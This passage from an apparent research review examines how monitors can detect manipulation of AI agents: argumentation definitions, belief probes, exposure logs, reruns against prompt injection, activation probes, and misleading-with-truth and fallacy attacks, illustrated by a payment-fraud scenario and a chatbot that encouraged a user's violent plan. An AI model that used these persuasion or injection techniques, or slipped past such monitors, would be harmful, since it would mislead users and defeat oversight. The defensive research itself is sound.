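The axioms don't produce the verdict either. When the chatbot answers, the man still believes that his question attacks the praise, and nothing supports the praise, so under the attack axiom he disbelieves the praise at the next step. But the example lists him as believing it again. Brännström and colleagues leave axioms for defence, in which one argument protects another by attacking its attacker, to future work. They also swap the two parties twice in their prose, where the man calls his own plan wise and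 the chatbot comes to believe it, though their table assigns both steps to the right party.

### Beliefs that nobody can observe

The more serious problem is that the definition treats the arguments as observable but both parties' beliefs as unobservable. In the example, the researchers filled in the beliefs by hand. They assumed that the man did not believe his stated purpose when he first gave it, so his opening line counts as a lie.

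*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) shows, however, that Chail's plan was older than the chatbot. He bought the crossbow on 9 November 2021 and joined Replika on 2 December. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, though he later felt that he had overstated how long he had been planning. His journal, parts of which he may have rewritten, states that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai, the chatbot.

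If he already believed in his purpose, the praise did not push that belief over a threshold, but it may still have done harm. One psychiatrist thought that being lonely, depressed and suicidal made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Checking whether a belief crosses a threshold would not show whether someone who already held it became more convinced or more ready to act on it.

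The four lines are also a tiny sample of the thousands of messages that he and the chatbot exchanged, according to the BBC (2023). In one of them, Hilliard notes, the chatbot told him that his purpose was to live. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that.

The researchers assumed that the chatbot did not believe its own praise and expected the user to accept it. But a chatbot that agrees with whatever users tell it, without predicting what they will believe, could have written the same words. It would not meet the intent condition, so the same conversation would not count as manipulation.

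### An honest answer that fits the definition

The definition would be unsafe to use on payments even with perfect knowledge of both parties' beliefs. In the honest version of the payment example, the supplier makes the request (A), the agent objects that nobody has telephoned (B), and the supplier truthfully answers that finance has confirmed the change (C). The agent then agrees to pay.

The agent's belief in A has changed, and the supplier expected it to. C attacks B and B attacks A, and the agent sees both links, but it doesn't think C bears on A directly. By the definition, the supplier has concealed C relative to A, even though the agent has just read C. All three conditions hold, so the honest supplier counts as a manipulator. The exchange has the same structure as the one with the chatbot, and any successful answer to an objection could have it too.

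If the definition also required a lie or a bluff, it would no longer count the honest supplier as a manipulator, but it would also miss people who manipulate with the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

### Earlier models of dishonest argument

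Formal work on dishonesty has mostly modelled it from the speaker's point of view. *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) models a debate in which a player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) illustrates this with a criminal trial. The defence argues that an eyewitness is unreliable because it was dark. The prosecutor replies that a light in the victim's apartment was on, but knows that the light was broken.

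Sakama ranks claims by how far they depart from what the player believes, and advises a dishonest player to depart no further than necessary. He also proves that an honest player who knows everything the opponent knows, and more, always wins. This is a reason to give a purchasing agent access to finance's records, although no agent will know everything a fraudster knows about himself. Players in the model build their arguments from rules they already hold or have received from the opponent, so the prosecutor can leave out the broken light, but a fraudster can't simply make up a confirmation.

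Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat intent as central to deception. Their deceiver, Donald, wants Ivan to believe something that Donald thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. Donald simulates what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer and looks for one that leads to the conclusion he wants. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying two probabilities, one for his estimate of Ivan's trust and one for his confidence in his model of Ivan's mind. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.48, which is enough for a reckless deceiver with a threshold of 0.25 but not for a cautious one with a threshold of 0.75.

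If Donald has no model of Ivan's mind, he isn't deceiving Ivan, even if Ivan ends up with a false belief. Sarkadi and colleagues wrote their agents in a programming language that represents beliefs explicitly, so an observer could look up what Donald intended. They assumed the values for trust and skill and gave no method for computing them.

The listener's side matters more to a monitor. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, give each party its own argument graph and a prediction of the other party's graph. An argument is *dishonest* if it is not acceptable in the speaker's own graph, and *suspicious* if it is not acceptable in the listener's prediction of the speaker's graph. For example, Alice urges Bob to join Professor Charlie's laboratory because Charlie is generous. Bob knows that Charlie is strict and that Alice knows it too, so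 he accuses her of hiding this. If she can't give an excuse, she counts as dishonest.

Alice can look suspicious even if she has an honest answer, such as that a strict professor will help Bob's career. In another version, she escapes suspicion by giving a string of dishonest excuses. Bob's prediction also contains only arguments he knows, so he can't suspect Alice of hiding something he has never thought of. Similarly, a purchasing agent that had never wondered who confirmed the account couldn't suspect anyone of hiding that information.

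### When the target is an AI agent

A monitor guarding an AI agent has one advantage over an observer of the chatbot case, because the agent's trace may show some of its beliefs. It might record that the agent doubted the new account before the supplier's second message and trusted it afterwards. Researchers can also estimate a model's beliefs by asking it the same question at different moments. But the monitor can't see the supplier's beliefs, only the messages he chose to send.

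A monitor may have more evidence of intent when the persuader is another agent run by the same company. If the chief-executive agent in the second phase of Project Vend had misled Claudius, the chief-executive agent's trace might have contained the plan. But Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may represent the world differently from people, so its planning may not be recognisable as planning to influence somebody, even if it has that result.

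They also describe a way to infer intent from behaviour. If a system changes its behaviour however it must to preserve its influence, it is probably planning for that influence. A monitor could have the purchasing agent raise different objections and watch whether the supplier's story changes to meet each one. But an honest supplier also wants to be paid and will answer each objection too. The test may show that the supplier is pursuing payment, but not that he is hiding whose account it is.

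### Whether intent is needed

Carroll and colleagues organise definitions of manipulation around four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They see a problem with requiring intent, because there is no agreed way to measure it in an AI system. They also see a problem with leaving it out, because the definition would then cover a system that tries a harmful behaviour once, by chance, and never adopts it. The law is also divided, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

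Some writers would replace intent with something easier to establish. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, suggests that foreseeable harm could be enough, as in negligence, or that an AI system could take its intention from its designer. In the purchasing agent's case, a foreseeability standard would cover a supplier who claims, without having checked, that finance has confirmed the account.

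The requirement that manipulation be hidden is just as open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because they class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) reply in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that guilt trips can manipulate people openly.

The monitor can decide whether to hold a payment without establishing intent. If a clerk mistypes the account number, the money goes to the wrong place, as it would in a fraud, and the company would want the monitor to stop it. Intent matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to correct a record or call the police. But dropping intent doesn't produce a usable test. Without intent and concealment, the formal definition requires only a change of belief, so it also covers the agents that cancelled the onion contract.

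## The view that the evidence lies outside the written reasoning

A monitor can measure a change in the agent's beliefs without working out anybody's reasons. It can question the agent before and after the supplier's message arrives, log who told the agent what, run the task again without the message, or read the model's internal activity.

One reason to use outside measurements is that tests based on argument depend heavily on what the agent writes down. The agent may write very little, and it writes after the persuader has had a chance to influence it. Outside measurements don't rely on the agent's own account, and they can also detect a hidden instruction that contains no argument.

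### Asking before and after

A belief probe can be as simple as a fixed question that the monitor puts to the agent at different times. The one in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) offers seven answers, from A for "strongly disagree" to G for "strongly agree". The researchers don't record which answer the model picks. They read the probability it gives to each letter, rescale the seven probabilities p₁ to p₇ so that they add up to 1, and calculate

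b = (0·p₁ + 1·p₂ + 2·p₃ + 3·p₄ + 4·p₅ + 5·p₆ + 6·p₇) / 6.

The result, *b*, runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose the statement is that the new account belongs to the supplier. Before the message, the purchasing agent gives 60 per cent to "neutral" and 20 per cent each to "somewhat disagree" and "lean to agree", so *b* is 0.47. Afterwards, the agent gives 50 per cent each to "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", so *b* is 0.92.

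The monitor should question a copy of the agent with the same context, because a question in the real conversation could change what the agent does. It also needs the model's probabilities. If it can't get them, it can instead ask the copy to choose between two statements or give a rating from 0 to 100, as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. In their tests on moral and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases after a debate with another model, and in 72.7 per cent when the other model set out to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9 and 27.2 per cent.

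Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6 per cent of cases, less often than its stated beliefs, while Claude's shifted in 40.0 per cent, more often than its stated beliefs. A monitor guarding payments should therefore ask the copy what it would do as well as what it believes. These questions would still cover only the claims somebody thought to ask about. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that a belief can also affect other work, such as how much an agent searches the web in a later task.

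### Recording who told the agent what

An exposure log records every item that reached the agent, along with who wrote it and how it got there. Keeping one requires control of the channels the agent reads from, but no access to the model. Unlike the provenance records that help against circular reasoning, it includes sources the agent never cites.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* combined exposure logs with belief probes in 4,400 simulated runs. Each run placed copies of one model in a social network whose follower links came from one of five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts. One agent, the persuader, had to advocate one of 55 policy statements, such as a ban on sales of new petrol cars by 2035. In half the runs, a second persuader argued the opposite. In each of ten rounds, the persuaders acted first. The other agents then read a limited feed and could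 post, comment, repost or like. They ended the round by answering the seven-point question. The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran every combination twice.

With one persuader, between 69 and 83 per cent of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's position, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22 to 52 per cent did. When a second persuader argued the opposite, average beliefs stayed much closer to the opinion the model gave of the statement outside the simulation. In a smaller test of 32 runs, the researchers reversed the opening statement but kept the same network, and agents generally moved the other way. This suggests that the content of the messages mattered, not just who was connected to whom.

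The log made it possible to estimate how far belief moved in a round for each extra item an agent had seen. These are the estimates for runs with two persuaders. A positive number means belief moved towards the statement.

| Extra item | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the supporter | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct from the opponent | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
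| Supporter's position, passed on by another agent | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Opponent's position, passed on by another agent | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

A single item had little effect, but an agent saw about 50 from each side. Over a whole run, the effect of direct exposure added up to 0.16–0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22–0.32 towards the opponent. Items passed on by other agents usually had much weaker effects. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which the opponent's position had as much effect when passed on by other agents as it did directly, so watching only the persuader would have missed part of the influence.

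These are associations, since the simulation did not assign exposures at random. With one persuader, the same calculation found effects of at most 0.0009 per item, some positive and some negative, although many agents changed their views. A complete log may therefore not show which item changed an agent's mind.

The persuaded agents' messages matter most to a monitor. By the second or third round, 94.0 per cent of them used a type of appeal a persuader had already used, such as an appeal to what other people think. But only 12.4 per cent of messages expressed a softening of the agent's position, 0.18 per cent a reversal and 0.11 per cent a hardening. With GPT-4o and one persuader, meanwhile, 53.4 per cent of agents ended up in favour of the statement after moving at least 0.1 towards it.

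The comparison is a little unfair, because it compares messages with agents. An agent that wrote ten messages and softened its position in one of them would have announced its change, even though the other nine didn't mention it. The figure for hardening is more informative, because every agent in the runs with one persuader started with a neutral or favourable stance. Movement towards the persuader should therefore mostly have appeared as hardening, and only about one message in 900 expressed any. However, the figures cover messages to other agents, not the private reasoning each agent wrote before acting, so a monitor reading that reasoning might have noticed more. The simulator also wrote a stance into each agent's instructions, so some agents may have been acting out a role.

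### Running the task again

A rerun tests whether a particular message changed the agent's choice. The monitor saves the agent's state just before it acts, changes only that message in a copy, and lets the copy choose again. The monitor needs control of the software around the model, including a way to prevent the copy from making real payments, but the model itself can be a closed commercial service. Models often give different answers to the same input, so the monitor may need several reruns to be confident.

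*MELON* (2025) hides the user's request from the copy. An agent working for its user should then act differently, so if it takes the same action, the instruction probably came from something it read. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, keep the user's request and instead remove instructions from the outside material, leaving the facts that the task needs. If the planned action then disappears, it depended on the text they removed. They tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, office, messaging and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed an average of 76.1 per cent of their users' tasks while under attack. The method raised false alarms in 2.06 to 5.15 per cent of harmless cases.

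The payment fraud would be a harder test. The claim that finance has confirmed the account is a false statement, not an instruction, so the cleaning step might leave it in, and the copy would still pay. Deleting the whole message would stop the payment, but it would also stop a legitimate one, because an agent can't pay into an account it doesn't know about. A better rerun would delete only the sentence about finance. If the copy then waits for confirmation, the payment depended on that sentence, and the monitor should check whether finance did confirm the account.

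### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers find the weights using examples for which they already know the answer. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, but it requires access to the inside of the model. AI developers have this access to their own models, and companies can have it to open-weight models they host themselves. Anthropic uses such probes to look for prompt injection in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*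 (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open-weight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. Before the model wrote anything, the probe judged whether the material the model had just read contained an injection. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random case with an injection scores higher than a random case without one, so guessing gives 0.5. On attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all new to the probes, the scores ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These scores are slightly inflated because the team chose each model's best layer using the test data.

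Dong and colleagues also had one small model, Qwen3-8B, read the records of other models' work. A probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as the probes on the models that had produced those records. A company that can't see inside its hosted agent could therefore pass the agent's records to a small model of its own and probe that model.

But high scores on this kind of test can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath reached 0.91 to 0.98 with seven simple statistics, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output, without looking at the model. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer. When Kale and Vishwanath removed the injection but kept the rest of the conversation, probes with the usual training still raised an alarm in a median of 80 per cent of cases. Adding harmless conversations like these to the training data cut the figure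 to 17 per cent. Even a good injection probe shows only that the agent has read an attack, which it may have ignored.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe to detect persuasion from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed artificial conversations, about 100 in which persuasion succeeded and about 100 in which it failed. They then applied the probe to real conversations in which one person asked another for a charitable donation. In one failed attempt, the score fell sharply when the second person refused, but rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes at the end, because the probe scored politeness as agreement.

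Following a belief through a long conversation is harder still. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This might be the change a monitor is meant to detect. But the paper also found that adjusting the activations in a fixed direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. The same reading of the activations may therefore mean different things early and late in the conversation.

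### Arguing for an answer already chosen

Activations could be most useful when a trace looks sound but had little to do with the decision. In *motivated reasoning*, a reasoner already has a conclusion in mind and looks for arguments that support it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to detect this. They gave Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions from MMLU (general knowledge), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

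Mirtaheri and Belkin posed each question with and without a hint, as other researchers have done to test whether traces are faithful. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer the model appeared to have given already, or a tag that marked one option as correct. They called a model's reasoning *motivated* if the model chose the hinted answer only when it saw the hint, and *aligned* if it chose that answer either way. They filtered out traces that mentioned an expert's opinion or a tag. A detector then had to distinguish motivated from aligned reasoning, although both argued for the hinted answer.

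Their text-reading monitor was GPT-5 nano, a small model, which saw the question, the hint, the trace and the answer. A probe that read the monitored model's activations before it had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano. A probe that read them at the end of the reasoning did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. The researchers also tested the early probes on a harder task, picking out future motivated reasoning from all the hinted questions, including those where the model would resist the hint. AUROC scores on this task were between 0.65 and 0.82.

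Another set of probes identified which answer the hint had favoured. At the end of the trace, they were right in more than 86 per cent of cases for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20 or 25 per cent for guessing. For Qwen on MMLU, with an expert's opinion as the hint, accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle and 95 per cent at the end. Information about the hint was evidently still available in the model when it produced its answer.

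A larger monitor might have narrowed the gap. Training the probes also depends on reruns, because Mirtaheri and Belkin had to rerun every question without the hint to find out which reasoning was motivated. A trained probe needs no further reruns, but nobody has shown that one trained on exam questions would work on a supplier's email.

Training can produce motivated reasoning without any hint. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs. They rewarded a preference for risky or safe choices, or for immediate or delayed gains, in four settings, and compliance with harmful requests in a fifth. They then told the models to follow written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and wrote more motivated reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite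 rated that reasoning from 1 to 5, and its rating was within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 sampled traces.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, since a trace may accurately record how a model talked itself into something. They found that motivated reasoning can sway a model acting as monitor, and they suggest activation probes as a possible remedy. Questioning the agent before and after a message would not reveal this problem, because the preference predates the message. Claudius may have been a similar case, if Anthropic is right that training made it too willing to grant requests.

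### Whether the belief should have changed

An argumentation theorist can reply that eloquence has no effect on a solver. But this advantage applies only to the calculation, because a persuader may still influence the language model that builds the graph.

The theorist's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that a probe can show that a belief changed but not whether it should have. A probe, a log and a rerun could have given equally dramatic results for the cancelled onion contract, where the change was right, and for the vote on "Big Dawg", where it was wrong. Beliefs also change when nobody is trying to persuade the agent. Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts without telling them to change their views, and Grok 4's stated beliefs then shifted in 27.2 per cent of cases. To decide whether a change was justified, somebody has to assess the reasons for it, as theories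 of argument try to do.

Supporters of outside evidence could say that a monitor needs facts more than theory. In the payment case, the monitor can settle the matter from finance's records without a graph, and it needs the log and the rerun only to find which claim to look up. But it still needs a critical question from argumentation theory to recognise that the claim needs checking because its source stands to gain. Some decisions also can't be settled by a lookup. For example, Claudius couldn't have found in any record whether a staff discount made sense when 99 per cent of its customers were staff.

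### One manipulated trace in 1,000

Because manipulation is rare, most of a detector's flags can be false, whether it uses probes or argument graphs. Suppose one trace in 1,000 involves manipulation, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 traces, 100 involve manipulation, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. An investigator would then have 5,085 flags to check, of which only 90, or about 1.8 per cent, are correct.

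The table gives the share of flags that are right for a detector that catches 90 per cent of manipulated traces. Catching every manipulated trace would raise the share to only 2.0 per cent, so reducing false alarms helps far more.

| False-alarm rate | One trace in 1,000 manipulated | One trace in 100 manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 8 per cent | 48 per cent |
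| 0.1 per cent | 47 per cent | 90 per cent |

The detectors that researchers have measured have the same problem. The lowest false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues report for their reruns is 2.06 per cent. At that rate, if one case in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one flag in 20 would be right, even if the method caught every attack. Kale and Vishwanath assume a higher attack rate of one tool output in 100. At the default threshold, the usual probe flags about 315,000 of every million outputs, and their improved version flags 74,000. Since only 10,000 of those outputs contain an attack, at most about 3 per cent of the usual probe's flags and 14 per cent of the improved probe's can be right. A stricter threshold, which flags 1 per cent of normal outputs in the training applications, is much more practical. At that threshold, in applications it had trained on, the improved probe still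 caught a median of 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

A low share of correct flags is tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check. Suppose the detector in the first example passed its 5,085 flags to a second detector with the same error rates. If the two made their mistakes independently, 81 real cases and about 250 false alarms would remain, so about one flag in four would be right. But two detectors that both respond to a change of belief won't make independent mistakes, because both will tend to flag the honest payment. Searching finance's records is a better second check because the result doesn't depend on how the agent reacted to the message.

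## Does manipulated reasoning have to be bad reasoning?

The tests for acceptability, circular support and broken rules of dialogue all check an argument for faults. They can reveal manipulation only if manipulated agents argue worse than other agents.

Logicians call a valid argument *sound* if its premises are also true. A monitor can check the steps in a trace but usually can't tell whether the premises are true. So the useful distinction for a monitor is between a good argument, whose steps hold up whether or not its premises are true, and a faulty one, in which a step fails.

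### Four ways to end up paying

The purchasing agent could pay into the new account in any of these cases:

- **Good argument, no manipulation:** The agent finds finance's confirmation in the company's own system. Company policy allows payment to a new account once finance has confirmed it, so the agent pays.
- **Good argument, manipulation:** A fraudster writes that finance has confirmed the account. The agent applies the same policy and pays. Its argument is valid, but the fraudster planted a false premise.
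- **Faulty argument, manipulation:** The agent objects that nobody has telephoned. The fraudster only repeats that the payment is urgent, and the agent drops its telephone rule and pays.
- **Faulty argument, no manipulation:** An honest supplier prints its new account number on an invoice. The agent notes that nobody has telephoned but never answers this objection. It decides that the account must be genuine because the last two invoices were. It pays, and the money reaches the supplier.

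The table shows how each test does, assuming that the monitor extracts the arguments correctly and has no access to finance's records.

| Case | Acceptability | Circular support | Rules of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument, no manipulation | correct silence | correct silence | correct silence |
| Good argument, manipulation | miss | miss | miss |
| Faulty argument, manipulation | caught | miss | caught |
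| Faulty argument, no manipulation | false alarm | correct silence | correct silence |

The search for circular reasoning would catch manipulation only if the agent had used its own note as evidence that the message was reliable. The definition based on hidden intent would work only for a monitor that knew the supplier's beliefs. A belief probe might well register a change in all four cases, since the agent starts out unsure and ends up paying.

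An agent that takes the word of somebody who stands to gain makes the same mistake whether that person is an honest supplier or a manipulator planting a premise. A defender of argumentation theory could call this bad reasoning, but it shows only that the agent was careless, not that it was manipulated.

### Misleading with the truth

There is a simple argument that deception must leave a fault somewhere. A valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion. So if someone deceives an agent into reasoning its way to a false belief, the agent must have used a false premise or a step that doesn't guarantee its conclusion.

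This is correct but doesn't help a monitor much. In a trace, a false premise looks just like a true one, and nearly all everyday reasoning relies on defeasible steps, like presuming that a regular supplier tells the truth. Pressure or guilt can also change what an agent does without giving it any false belief.

A manipulator can mislead an agent using only true premises. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes an attack in which every piece of evidence is true, but the agent comes to believe in a causal link that doesn't exist. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a writer, an editor and a director assembled true fragments around a rumour and put them in a misleading order. The agents that read them filled in times, numbers and intentions that the fragments didn't establish, and the errors remained after further review.

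A fraudster could similarly write that finance opened a ticket about the new account on Monday and that the account has been active since Tuesday. Both statements may be true. The agent may conclude that finance approved the account, when finance had opened the ticket to ask who owned the account. That inference is weak, and a monitor could object to it, but the traces of unmanipulated agents are full of similar guesses that turn out right.

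One sentence can be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a single sentence, grounded in a source, to target the unstated principle linking a model's evidence to its conclusion. With up to ten attempts per question, they overturned an average of 54.9 per cent of initially correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0 per cent from open-weight ones.

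### Fallacies with and without a persuader

Many manipulators do use bad arguments. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how well six models resist ten common fallacies. They asked factual questions with one correct answer, and continued only if the model knew that answer and didn't accept a false one when they merely asserted it. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer. The table shows how often, as a percentage of cases, two of the larger models had still not accepted the false answer after all three arguments.

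| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93 | 93 |
| Appeal to authority | 80 | 80 |
| Straw man (distorting the other side's view) | 57 | 85 |
| Equivocation (using a word in two senses) | 29 | 87 |

Circular reasoning, which a program can find with a simple search, was among the fallacies these models resisted best. Equivocation worked far better on Llama, and it is hard to find in an argument graph. For example, a supplier might write that finance "confirmed", meaning that it confirmed receipt of an email, and the agent might think finance confirmed the account. If the monitor records both meanings as one claim, the graph won't show the error.

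These results are limited because the models that wrote the fallacious arguments could also use invented facts, so a model that gave in may have believed a false premise rather than fallen for the fallacy. Another limitation is that the six models date from 2023 and 2024.

On one set of questions, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step before answering. This raised its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points, but lowered it by about 2 points for appeals to authority, the kind of argument a fraudster makes by citing the finance department.

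A manipulated trace can also look orderly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding an irrelevant passage to economics exam questions cut the accuracy of 38 models from 62 to 49 per cent. The passage damaged the substance of the reasoning but left its form intact.

Models make many mistakes even when no one is trying to persuade them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each solution. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained a genuine error, and 24 of those still reached the right answer.

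In 22 of these 24, the error did little harm because the model had corrected it, it concerned a side issue, or it was too small to affect the answer. In the other two, the argument itself failed. Part of one question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The answer was correct, since the frequency also falls, but the model had reasoned from the wrong quantity.

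Small models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning much more often. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50 to 69 per cent of correct answers from three small models rested on flawed reasoning, by the study's own scoring method. If a company runs its purchasing agent on a small model, a test for faulty arguments is therefore likely to flag many correct payments.

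### Winning a debate and sounding convincing

A persuader might still be easy to catch if the most convincing arguments tended to be weak ones. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares how convincing debaters seem with how well they do under formal rules. Its platform, PERSUASIO, runs debates under an adapted version of Prakken's protocol.

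The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine model configurations. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated alone, as a team of specialised sub-agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database. They held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other in 144 of them, a student debated a model in 36, and two students debated in 12.

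A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Debates that went on too long counted as draws. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements in all. The researchers turned both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

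exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

The model configurations took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking of perceived persuasiveness, but the formal ranking was led by a student whom the crowd placed 15th. The crowd's favourite, the GPT-4o team with the database, came 13th in the formal ranking. The two rankings agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They put 38 per cent of pairs of debaters in opposite orders.

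Robinson and colleagues interpret this as showing that models are strong on rhetorical polish and people on sound argument. Their table supports a weaker conclusion. Students took five of the top ten places in the formal ranking, but also all of the bottom eight. The average place in that ranking was 8th for the models and 14th for the students, so the models did better on both rankings, though by a smaller margin on the formal one.

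The formal ranking is also a doubtful measure of good argument. Each debater decided for itself when it had lost, so a stubborn debater could outrank a reasonable one. Under the same rule, a fraudster would formally win against a purchasing agent that gave in. The data were sparse because many pairs never met, and Mistral Medium on its own, which came second, never faced a student. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

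Formal rules may even help a persuader. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had people debate topics of their own choice with either ordinary ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow DE, a set of dialogue rules derived from Mackenzie's DC. Of those who debated ordinary ChatGPT, 3 per cent said they had changed their position, compared with 11 per cent of those who debated GPT-4 Turbo with the DE instructions.

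The comparison covers only 10 debates without the rules and 28 with them. The model that followed the rules also wrote down its view of the opponent's strategy before each turn, which may have helped it as much as the rules did. If the difference is real, a monitor shouldn't treat following the rules as a sign that a persuader is honest.

de Wynter and Yuan then asked four other models to grade the debates, for instance on whether a speaker gave reasons for a claim and whether those reasons strengthened it. Five professional annotators did the same. On a similar scale, the annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.86, while the models' average agreement with them was at most 0.3. Models often found no reasons where people had found some. All four graders are now old, but the result is a warning against assuming that a model that argues persuasively can also recognise a good argument.

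### Persuasion by logic, pressure and flattery

In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) compared several persuasion tactics. They asked an agent which of two opposing claims it agreed with, for example on whether research into climate geoengineering should go ahead. Another model then argued for the opposite claim using one tactic. The researchers asked again immediately afterwards, and once more after eight unrelated questions. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent changed its position and hadn't changed back by the end.

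| Tactic | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 33 | 87 |
| Logical appeal | 63 | 42 | 72 |
| Authority | 69 | 44 | 75 |
| Evidence | 68 | 46 | 81 |
| Urgency | 66 | 42 | 66 |
| Anchoring (a large demand, then a smaller one) | 65 | 43 | 68 |

On GPT-4.1 nano, appeals to authority worked best, but only 6 points better than logical appeals. On Mistral Nemo, logical appeals did as well as urgency and slightly worse than the other tactics. On Llama, using no tactic worked best. A persuader who avoided authority and urgency because a monitor might recognise them would therefore lose little by switching to logical appeals. The logical appeals weren't necessarily good arguments, since a model was instructed to write them and the questions had no agreed answers. But a monitor would have to look hard to find a fault in arguments of this kind.

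The researchers also tested whether persuasion affects a later, unrelated task. After a persuasive conversation, agents spent 56 per cent longer on web research and visited 16.3 per cent more domains than after a neutral conversation of the same structure. But they took only about 15 per cent longer than agents that had no earlier conversation, and visited slightly fewer domains. Web activity rose whether or not the persuasion had worked, and agents that were easier to persuade didn't reliably show larger changes. So the conversation itself seems to have mattered, but the study doesn't show that a new belief caused the change.

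An argument test would detect little even if an effect of this kind were real. If a conversation about online privacy makes an agent search differently for diabetes treatments, the agent's trace may contain no argument connecting the two. Each step of the medical research may be reasonable, and the influence would appear only in which sources the agent read.

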